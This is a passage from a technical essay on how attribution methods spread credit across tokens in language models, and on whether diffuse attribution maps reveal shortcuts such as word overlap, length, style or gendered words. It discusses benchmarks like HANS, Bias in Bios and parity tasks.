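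Measured per token, AT2 got better at telling relevant text from filler as the texts grew longer, although Zhang and colleagues describe the falling ratios as a collapse in accuracy. The figure for equal scores implies that the three relevant parts have about 72 tokens in the Mistral runs. AT2 gave the average relevant token 3.3 times the score of the average filler token at 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times at 10,000. But at 10,000 tokens, filler tokens outnumbered relevant ones by 138 to 1, and their small scores added up to 94% of the total. For the gradient norm, the average relevant token scored only about 1.5 times as much as the average filler token at both lengths.

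This is a problem for measures of spread. If AT2's scores at 10,000 tokens were uniform within the relevant parts and uniform within the filler, their normalised entropy would be 0.99, so the map would look almost perfectly diffuse even though the model is copying one word from one sentence.

### A method that rewards concentration

ABO, short for attention bias optimisation, grew out of a version of the test with three contradictory passwords. The models tended to answer with the first. When Zhang and colleagues added a growing bias to the attention logits of the second password's sentence, the probability of that password rose from about 14% to about 40% and the answer flipped. ABO turns this into an attribution method. It gives each token $i$ a bias $\alpha_i$, shared by all heads and layers, and searches for the biases that minimise

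$$-\log p_{\alpha}(y) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term keeps the model's answer $y$ probable. The second is a penalty in which $\sigma$ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1, so the penalty increases with every token whose bias stays high. The penalty lowers all the biases, and the first term counteracts this for tokens the answer depends on. The biases at the end of the search are the scores.

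ABO roughly doubles the best existing hit ratio at 1,000 tokens and nearly triples it at 10,000, though at 10,000 about 85% of its score still falls on the wrong tokens. But some of this concentration comes from the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ would favour a sparser map of the same model, much as a smaller $K$ does in LIME, so ABO's spread isn't a neutral measurement either.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tokens from question-answering texts and recorded how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly.

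| Tokens removed | Random order | Gradient norm | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 41.0% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
| 95% | 0% | 10.1% | 36.2% | 51.2% |

The gradient norm did little better than equal scores on the password test, yet here it identifies the half of a text that can be removed with little effect on the model. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but the order of the scores can be informative even when their spread is mostly noise.

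### Whether the filler does nothing

The password test assumes that the irrelevant prose has "zero causal influence" on the answer. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the test's design and don't measure it.

The assumption is probably false if taken literally. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that irrelevant text lowers the logit of the correct answer. Tokens can matter even when the model can't attend to them. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), the evidence and the question stayed visible while a mask hid everything between them, and performance fell by at least 7.9% with 30,000 hidden tokens. On a programming benchmark, Llama-3's performance fell by 50% with hidden tokens and by 19.4% with blank space.

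These effects are too small, or of the wrong kind, to explain the misplaced scores. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, the damage levels off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, but the misplaced share keeps growing with length. Much of the harm from hidden tokens seems to come from hiding them, since Liu found that the same neutral filler did almost no damage when it was visible. In the password test, the model could still find the password without the earplug essay but not without the secret sentence, so it is hard to see how the essay could deserve 94% of the credit.

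Dropping the signs can inflate the filler's share too, because thousands of small positive and negative scores then no longer cancel.

In the example that Zhang and colleagues show, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". They conclude that the methods give high scores to tokens that are prominent in attention but don't matter. Scores on such tokens can be correct in other tasks. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and function words consistently lowers accuracy, most of all when a task depends on small facts in a long text. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that in some layers of GPT-2, performance was high with only the question mark's internal representation and low without it. But the full stops in the earplug essay have no information about the password, so this defence doesn't apply to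 them.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues tested whether attribution methods rank the tokens that determine the label highest, regardless of those tokens' share of the total attribution. They inserted invented tokens such as #0 and #1 into copies of texts from real datasets and set the labels according to those tokens. In the single-token version, #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. In the token-in-context version, these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present. In the ordered-pair version, both tokens appear and the first one determines the label.

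The altered copies made each training set 20% larger. On test texts in which the planted tokens determined the label, models trained with these copies were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without them were 50% accurate. Bastings and colleagues could therefore be confident that the planted tokens determined the models' answers. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put a single special token into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a model could not treat every text with a special token as a separate kind of input.

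They used two measures. Precision is the share of the planted tokens ranked in the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list an analyst must go to find them all. The table shows precision on SST2 film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
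|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT finds only about half of the ordered pair in the LSTM, and input times gradient shows the opposite pattern. Small settings matter as much as the choice of method. Taking the mean of the gradient instead of its length cuts precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. For integrated gradients on BERT, the padding baseline scores 0.79 and the mask baseline 0.71 on single tokens in SST2, but on the longer IMDB reviews the padding baseline scores 0.28 and the mask baseline 0.99.

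Mean rank can differ widely between attribution methods with similar precision. For ordered pairs in toxic comments, the LSTM's gradient norm and gradient mean had precision of 0.56 and 0.60. But to find both tokens, an analyst would have to read, on average, 13 places down the list ranked by gradient norm and 21 places down the list ranked by gradient mean.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. Their results are good evidence that it ranks these tokens highly, though they come from a single training run per model. They don't test how widely the method spreads attribution across the input. Suppose a planted shortcut token gets 5% of the attribution score in a 200-token review and the other 199 tokens share the rest equally. Precision is perfect because the planted token ranks first, yet normalised entropy is 0.99, close to its maximum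 of 1.

### Preferences for certain words and positions

Another control uses data in which no token should matter. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, gave random labels to strings of 20 tokens, such as random sequences of full stops and commas. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on these strings with ten random seeds each, and neither model did better than chance. They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked first in each test string.

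An unbiased attribution method should select every position about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from this using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On the strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a distance of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the string. The distances for integrated gradients were 0.11 and 0.16. But in ModernBERT, integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas, which the plain gradient hardly did. On average, ModernBERT showed no more position bias than BERT on any of the three artificial datasets, but it showed more bias towards particular tokens.

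Some of this preference may come from the network itself. A network with random labels still produces an output, and the first input token could affect that output more than the others. However, the methods disagreed about the same networks, so at least some of the preference must come from the methods. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the other five was also furthest from an even choice of positions. For preferences between tokens, this held in four of the six. Disagreement between methods is therefore a useful warning, although methods can also agree on a wrong answer.

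Two standard tests of faithfulness, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, did not reveal the problem. Sufficiency reruns the model with only the top tokens, and comprehensiveness reruns it without them. Both scores were close to zero for all six methods, including the plain gradient, because a classifier at chance has no real prediction that removing tokens could weaken.

Kamp and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise causal statements, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each test text joined three sentences, and each set of three appeared in all six orders, so the decisive sentence came first, second and third equally often. The token with the highest attribution score in BERT still fell slightly too often in the last sentence, especially when the text had no causal statement. In those negative texts, the attribution methods also picked out more punctuation and function words. Labels that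 depend on the absence of something are poorly suited to measuring spread, because no word in the text is evidence for them.

### How flat attention produces even scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each step it divides the value among the numbers that produced it, keeping the total constant. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result can depend on how a programmer writes a formula.

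Their example is the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. AttnLRP, a recent version of LRP for transformers, splits a product's score equally between its two factors. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, then $x_3$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The two networks always give the same output, but the largest score moves from $x_3$ to $x_1$. Leave-one-out gives each variable 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

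Another error creates spread directly. When an attention head's logits are all equal, softmax gives every token the same positive weight, and LRP then divides the head's value evenly among the tokens. If the inputs are all close to zero, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so the even scores only reflect softmax's default of equal weights. But when the logits are large and similar, removing a single token could change the output a lot even though attention looks flat, and LRP's local approximation misses this.

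You et al. tested the effect of softmax by comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older version that treats the attention weights as fixed and passes relevance only through the value vectors. On SST sentences, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers of BERT. On IMDB, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had a correlation of about zero on both datasets.

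However, leave-one-out is a questionable standard for long reviews. You and colleagues also removed tokens in order of their scores and measured how well each method's ranking separated important tokens from unimportant ones. On IMDB, leave-one-out scored 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP, probably because leave-one-out misses redundant words, which are common in long reviews. Low agreement with leave-one-out on IMDB is therefore only weak evidence that a method is wrong.

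### Larger models and missing explanations

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, tested attribution on tasks in which a model has to infer a rule from examples in its prompt. If an example turns "aa" into "aaaa", the rule could be to add two letters or to double them. An example that turns "vvv" into "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. In the basic version, only one of the ten examples was decisive in this way. Ye and colleagues added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive one ranked first or in the top two.

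Ye and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters on the tasks and examined only correct answers. The gradient norm often beat more elaborate gradient methods, and integrated gradients did worst of the gradient methods. All of them tended to do worse on larger models, which could confound any comparison across model sizes. If larger models generalise better and attribution is also less accurate on them, scores could become more diffuse as generalisation improves, even if the larger models rely on no more of the text. The study measured which example ranked highest, not how widely the scores were spread, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

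Erasing each example in turn worked best, but in one task it ranked the decisive example first in only 56% of cases. In that task, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had to choose between picking the letter in a fixed position and picking the odd one out. The model defaulted to the fixed-position rule. Without the decisive example, it was right 98% of the time when that rule was correct and 0.5% of the time when the other rule was. It would therefore have answered about half of the questions correctly anyway, and for those questions no single example should have scored highly. Evenly spread attribution would be accurate there, but it would reflect the model's default rather than careful use of all ten examples.

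### Tokens the model wrote itself

A language model adds each token it writes to its own input, so earlier parts of an answer can receive attribution for later parts. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured this by applying integrated gradients to short answers that OLMoE, an open model, gave to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the opening token, which serves as an attention sink.

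An analyst who sees high attribution scores on the words a model has already generated could easily conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict that an adjective comes next, so they should score highly. But they don't explain why the adjective is "noir". To find that out, the analyst should compute attribution over only the words of the prompt.

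Counting earlier output words as well as the prompt also changes the spread, even though the model and its answer stay the same. Suppose that the earlier output words "Le", "chien" and "est" each get 0.2 of the attribution for "noir", while "black" in the prompt gets 0.28 and the other six prompt words get 0.02 each. The normalised entropy over all ten words is 0.78. If only the seven prompt words count, "black" has 0.7 of the total and the normalised entropy is 0.59.

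Rescaling the old scores is only an approximation, though. When Nguyen reran the method with the earlier answer tokens held fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the first, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56%. Explaining the token's probability instead of its logit had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.62.

The prompt also influences an answer indirectly, because it affects the early tokens, which affect later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for this influence by passing the scores of generated tokens back to the prompt. On two datasets, this improved faithfulness in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The same answer therefore has at least three reasonable attribution maps, and their spread can differ.

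Nguyen's results also complicate the advice to check that integrated gradients add up to the right total. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its sub-networks, and the selection changes along the path from the baseline. With 200 steps, the scores missed the total by a median of 47%, or 17% when the selection was held fixed. Even so, removing tokens in the order of their scores beat random removal for 91% of the answer tokens. Scores with the wrong total can therefore still rank tokens usefully, but the error matters more for spread, which depends on the sizes of the scores.

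### Checks on a diffuse map

An analyst needs to know how widely the attribution method spreads its scores when a network relies on a single word before treating classifier B's diffuse scores as a fact about B. One way to find out is to plant a one-word shortcut in the same kind of reviews, train the same network on them, confirm that the word decides the answer, and measure the spread with the same method. If normalised entropy is 0.95 in that test, a value of 0.95 for B is no evidence that B uses many words. A comparison with classifier A needs this control for both networks, because a method can work on one and fail on the other.

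The spread should also persist when the baseline or the attribution method changes. In *DMDIntel* (2026), integrated gradients highlighted a few toxic words in hate-speech data, while the paper's own method highlighted a broader set. Masking each method's top tokens lowered performance by comparable amounts. A test that both a narrow map and a broad one pass can't establish how many words the model uses.

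A stricter check is to remove all the low-scoring tokens at once. If they hold half of the attribution and B's output doesn't change without them, that half is either noise or credit for redundant words. Removing the high-scoring words instead helps to distinguish the two, because only redundant words can still support the answer.

The way the analyst removes words can affect the result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated kind of change and that change is valid. Masking is valid only if the model saw masked text in training. For models that did not, neutral replacement text is probably safer. The analyst should also remove the same amount of text for every map being compared. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some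 tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score. A map with high scores everywhere then keeps more of the text, and can look more faithful for that reason alone.

For generated text, the analyst should decide which tokens can receive attribution before looking at the scores, and use the same rule for both models. If one model's attribution map is more diffuse only when formatting tokens and earlier answer tokens are included, the extra spread doesn't reflect a difference in how the two models use the question.

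## Whether shortcuts always rest on a few words

Even if classifier B passes these checks and a dozen words do affect its answer, it could still be using a shortcut, because some cues are properties of a whole text or of the relation between two texts. Researchers have mostly studied such cues through models' answers and have seldom computed attribution scores for them. So in most of the cases below, studies have found the shortcut, but the claim that attribution scores would be spread across many words is an inference from how the cue works.

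### Word overlap

The best-documented diffuse shortcut comes from natural language inference, where a model predicts "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this prediction is correct if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but wrong if it is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words in a different order.

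*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the HANS test set to catch models that use this rule or either of two narrower versions. Under the subsequence rule, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent rule, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause it contains, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

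HANS has ten sentence templates for each rule and 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. The rule gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half, so a model that always follows it scores 50%. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of any of the verbs, so a model can't succeed by judging plausibility. They used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction the templates need.

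Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn the overlap rule. In about 2,400 of the 392,702 training examples, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The rule is right in 2,158 of these and wrong in 261. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right with a second shortcut based on negation, which leaves only 128 examples that clearly contradict the overlap rule.

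The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS, and their accuracy was mostly below 10% where that answer was wrong. BERT did best on some templates, scoring 49% on clauses that follow words like "if" but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Crowd workers were 75% accurate on entailment and 77% on non-entailment, so their mistakes didn't come from favouring "entailment".

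Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data largely solved the problem without lowering BERT's accuracy on MNLI, so the cause was probably the original data more than the network. But when McCoy and colleagues left passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses out of the added examples, BERT got all such sentences wrong in testing. They suggest that it had learned to treat any passive premise as non-entailment. If so, the added examples had replaced a shortcut that uses most of the words with one that depends on a few grammatical markers.

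Newer results vary widely. The table combines three papers. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) retrained BERT and its successor RoBERTa. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and generate no text.

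| Model | HANS items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | all | 52% |
| RoBERTa | all | 74% |
| LLaMA and Qwen, fine-tuned on a little MNLI data | non-entailment only | 39–50% |
| Decision models below 1 billion parameters | non-entailment, constituent rule | 16–21% |
| Decision models of 3 billion parameters or more | balanced sample of 300 | 89–94% |

The larger decision models mostly avoid the shortcut, although they may have been trained on similar sentences because HANS has been public since 2019. One of the two small decision models had the highest accuracy of all, 96%, on an ordinary inference test. The LLaMA and Qwen results suggest that fine-tuning on MNLI can still leave a recent model at or below chance on the difficult half of HANS.

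Low scores on HANS are consistent with an overlap rule but don't prove that a model uses one. Ravuru and Srivastava tested more directly whether a classifier uses surface patterns in MNLI. They had a language model propose patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, and kept the ten that best predicted a label. They then had GPT-4o edit sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label.

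BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The six that both models used included three versions of word overlap and one pattern based on the length of the hypothesis. The three that only BERT used all predicted contradiction, the label that negation words predict. RoBERTa, the better model, therefore used fewer cues for contradiction but still used overlap and length. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone.

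None of these experiments measured attribution on HANS, but a simple model shows what to expect. Its output is the fraction of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, and a masked word matches nothing. For the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the output is 1. "Actor", "paid" and "judge" each contribute a fifth of this, but only when the word is unmasked in both sentences, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1 in the premise and 0.1 in the hypothesis. Each occurrence of "the" gets 0.13 in the hypothesis and 0.07 in the premise, while "was" and "by" get 0.

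The normalised entropy over the twelve tokens is 0.92. Swapping "judge" and "actor" in the premise makes the answer wrong but leaves every word's score the same. The zero scores for "was" and "by" are more informative than the spread. Without those words, the premise would be "The judge paid the actor", so a model that understands the sentence has to use them.

A real network might not produce such an even map. In Li and colleagues' example, the two sentences had four words in common, but most of the attribution was on "sweeney", which was not one of them. This is a reason to measure attribution on HANS rather than assume that every overlap error looks diffuse.

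### Shuffled sentences

The overlap rule ignores word order, and many models' answers don't depend on it either. One model that McCoy and colleagues tested had no access to word order, yet it scored 72% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. Experiments with shuffled sentences test whether models that can use word order need it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, shuffled words or removed whole classes of words from the test sentences of eight language models. They measured how much of each model's performance above chance survived:

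$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. After shuffling, the four open models kept 32% to 52% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. They kept at most 27% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer surface cues. With all nouns removed, the open models kept 47% to 70% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI without nouns, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

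If shuffling the input words doesn't change a model's answers, the model may be using either a diffuse shortcut, based on a loose impression of all the words, or a shortcut based on one word. For example, shuffling doesn't affect a classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "never".

To find out which cues survived, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 316 new sentence pairs that none of the models could have seen. About half followed MNLI's style, and the rest avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The table gives the range of $R$ across the models.

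| Words left in the text | MNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model tested did worse on the MNLI-style pairs when function words were removed. A good part of the performance on MNLI that survives shuffling therefore seems to come from a few small words, including "not", "no" and "never". This counts against treating shuffling experiments as evidence of diffuse shortcuts.

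The explanation may not apply to every model. On MNLI itself, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a simple classifier trained only on the hypotheses to identify pairs with strong word cues. When the nouns were removed, three of the open models lost less accuracy on those pairs, but GPT-4o lost 9.2 percentage points more on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the hosted models may use cues that the simple classifier can't detect, such as word overlap.

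Good performance on damaged text also doesn't show how a model handles intact text. On the new pairs without cues, all eight models were 93% to 98% accurate before any words were removed, so they could draw the inference without a cue. A model may use a cue in shuffled text only because shuffling has left little else to use.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not compute attribution scores, which are assigned to individual words and so would not capture word order. If a model ignores order, a word's score should stay the same wherever the word is placed, but a single attribution map of the original sentence can't show whether it would.

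### Spanish code and English prose

In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to classify two kinds of passage: code with Spanish text and prose in English. Either the language or the presence of code was enough to separate the classes. The researchers then tested the model on Spanish prose and code with English text, where the two cues conflict. It classified these passages by language.

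The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including tone, truthfulness, medical vocabulary and single inserted words, in 663 pairs. For features $A$ and $B$, they measured $d_{AB}$, the average log-odds with which the classifier followed $A$ rather than $B$ on the two held-out kinds of passage. A value of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of $A$. They found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength $s$, such that

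$$d_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts the result. Strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92% of the time for fine-tuned classifiers and 96% of the time for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits throughout the text, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. In one test, the classifier was trained on emotional passages that contained lies and flat-toned passages that were true. It then confidently classified a flat-toned passage by its tone, even though every sentence in it was false.

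The probe relied more on cues that run through a whole text because its input is an average over all the tokens, and a cue in every token moves that average far more than a cue in one token out of 150. The strength of a feature in the probe closely tracked how far it moved the average. In fine-tuned classifiers, by contrast, many single inserted strings were much stronger than their effect on the average would suggest, so fine-tuning can pick up both one-word and diffuse shortcuts.

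Diffuse shortcuts may also be harder to remove. When the researchers added one of the two missing kinds of passage to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier classified 69% of the other missing kind correctly. When the competing cue was leetspeak, the extra passages hardly helped.

These results call for some caution because AI systems did most of the coding, and the researchers think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong. They still put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. They also constructed the pairs, so the win rates don't measure how common diffuse shortcuts are in ordinary data.

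The experiment measured which cue the classifier followed, not how much each token contributed. Still, nearly every word in a Spanish passage is evidence of its language, so a classifier that relies on the language need not depend heavily on any one of them. Leave-one-out could overlook the cue altogether because it tends to miss redundant words. In Delaunay's example with just two redundant cues, removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. With 150 redundant words, the change from deleting one would probably be too small to notice.

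### Gendered words in biographies

Some shortcuts involve many tokens but only a few kinds of word. Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies used to test whether a model can identify each person's occupation. In one version, every biography is of a nurse or a professor, and gender matches occupation perfectly in the training data. On balanced test data, a linear probe on a small language model was 93% accurate after training on balanced data, but only 63% accurate after training on the biased data.

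Researchers then deleted the pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies and retrained the probe on the biased data. Its accuracy rose to 86.5%. A probe on an earlier layer reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% on its worst group. Within the same layer, which is the fairer comparison, deleting these words recovered about 24 of the 30 lost percentage points. Other signs of gender, such as first names, may account for some of the rest.

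Like the average-of-cues model, this probe averages over all the tokens, so each "she" or "her" adds a little to the result. Suppose five gendered words in a 60-word biography each get 0.1 of the attribution, and the other 55 words share the rest equally. The normalised entropy is 0.86, which looks diffuse, although half of the attribution is on the gendered words, which have nothing to do with the occupation.

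Those figures are hypothetical, but researchers did use attribution in an earlier experiment on the same task. They scored the model's internal features with a method based on integrated gradients, read through the high-scoring ones and switched off 55 that seemed irrelevant to the occupation. This raised accuracy to 88.5%. In a later replication, switching off only the ten features that come directly after the word embeddings gave an accuracy of 85.6%. Most of the bias therefore came from recognisable words. Attribution helped to find it once people had judged what each feature meant, which they did without using the spread of the scores.

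### Length and style in answer scoring

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores the language model's answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If the preferred answers are usually longer or use more headings, the reward model can learn to score answers on length or headings instead of quality.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for such patterns in RewardBench2, a 2025 benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In the part that tests whether answers stay on the subject, nine of the ten strongest patterns did not involve particular words. Most concerned length or formatting, and they predicted that an answer was rejected. In another part, where the labels were supposed to be neutral, the odds of a label still doubled when the length pattern was present (an odds ratio of 2.0). Headings predicted the label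 in the part on factual accuracy.

Other cues in the same benchmark were concentrated. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the label every time. All these figures describe the data, because Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model. The Spanish-code experiment did include reward models, trained on preferences in which quality and style went together. The style features that had prevailed in the experiment's classifiers also tended to prevail in the reward models. Planted triggers, which an attacker hides in training data to control a model's behaviour, can also be a style or a sentence structure instead of a word.

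An attribution map can fail to reveal a strong cue such as length. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to the score for every token, so a 300-token answer gets 3 points for its length. If the attribution method replaces tokens with a mask, the text still has 300 tokens and the score doesn't change, so every token gets zero attribution. If the method deletes tokens instead, each gets 0.01 and the normalised entropy is 1. The same model and answer can therefore produce either a perfectly diffuse map or no attribution at all, and neither result identifies length as the cue.

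### Grouping tokens by concept

All these cues might seem diffuse only because the methods score one token at a time. If the analyst scored "gender" or "formatting" as a unit, the attribution could be concentrated. In the hypothetical biography, the five gendered words together receive half of the attribution, and treating them as one unit lowers the normalised entropy from 0.86 to 0.67. Five average words would together receive only 8%.

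Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) introduced ConceptX in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*. The method picks out the words in a prompt that carry the most meaning, replaces different combinations of them with neutral alternatives, and measures how much the meaning of the model's response changes. A word's score is the average difference between responses with and without it. An analyst can also measure how close each response comes to a chosen idea, such as "woman".

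On 240 prompts that ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and were designed to provoke stereotyped answers, ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases for all three models tested. TokenSHAP, which scores every token, did so in fewer than 10%.

This is encouraging, but part of the gap may arise because ConceptX ranks fewer words. If a prompt has 20 words and ConceptX considers eight, including the gender word, a random ranking would put that word in the top two 25% of the time with ConceptX and 10% of the time with TokenSHAP. Amara and colleagues also tested film reviews by removing each method's top-scoring word, with mixed results. Removing TokenSHAP's choice changed the predicted sentiment more for one model, but some versions of ConceptX had a slightly larger effect for the other.

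ConceptX's "concepts" are also single words, so it doesn't combine the scores of related ones. It considers only nouns, verbs, proper nouns and adverbs, so it can find "woman" but would leave out "she" and "her", which provide much of the gender cue in Bias in Bios. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that it may overlook function words that matter, such as negations.

A method that combined related words would work well for the biographies if the analyst thought of gender, but it would be less useful for the other cases. In a Spanish passage, the group is the whole text, and a single score for the whole text can't separate its language from its content. Translating the passage would separate them, but that is a counterfactual edit and needs no attribution scores. With word overlap, the natural groups are the matching words, such as "actor" in both sentences. A competent model would compare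 those words too, so a high score for each pair would look reassuring even if the model was relying on overlap alone. Grouping wouldn't help with length, because length isn't tied to any particular words.

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid some of these problems by writing patterns as code. A few lines of code can count shared words or measure length across a whole text, which a search for single words that predict a label can't do. But they concede that their approach misses shortcuts based on topic or style, which are hard to reduce to a true-or-false test.

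## How many words the correct rule needs

A correct rule can depend on one sentence of a long report, as with the river's secret code, or on the whole text, as in deciding whether it has an odd number of words. If a rule uses $k$ of the $n$ tokens and each of them matters equally, faithful attribution scores for it have a normalised entropy of

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln n}$$

For 10 tokens out of 100, this gives 0.5. A model that has learned the rule should come close to this value, so a higher number is as bad a sign as a lower one. In an artificial task the experimenter chooses $k$, so such tasks are useful for testing whether spread and generalisation are correlated.

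### The parity of a sum

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers between 0 and 19 is odd or even. As with the imaginary parity model, every token matters, because changing any one number from odd to even flips the answer. The shortcut is to report whether the largest number is odd or even. The numbers 3, 8, 14, 6 and 2 add up to 33, so the right answer is "odd", but the shortcut gives "even" because 14 is even.

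The shortcut and the correct rule agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training examples. At 50% the shortcut is useless. Chou and Hoang tested each model on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and counted a run as generalising if the model got all of them right at any check during training. They ran each setting 30 times with different random seeds. The table gives the share of runs that generalised.

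| Model | 50% agreement | 70% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Surprisingly, the two-layer models did better when the training data favoured the shortcut more strongly. Chou and Hoang suggest that when the shortcut gives the right answer on 90% of training examples, a model soon learns it and has almost no error left to learn from on those examples. The other 10% then dominate training. By the end of training in the two-layer, two-head models, the gradient from this 10% was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the rest. A model with room for a second rule can use this signal to learn the sum, while a one-layer model seems to get stuck.

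At the end of training, they also measured the attention from the final position to the largest number, averaged over all heads and layers. The number of runs is in brackets.

| Model and agreement | Attention, runs that generalised | Attention, runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head, 90% | no such runs | 0.987 (30) |
| Two layers, one head, 90% | 0.150 (16) | 0.544 (14) |
| Two layers, two heads, 90% | 0.224 (23) | 0.623 (7) |
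| One layer, one head, 50% | 0.199 (10) | 0.072 (20) |
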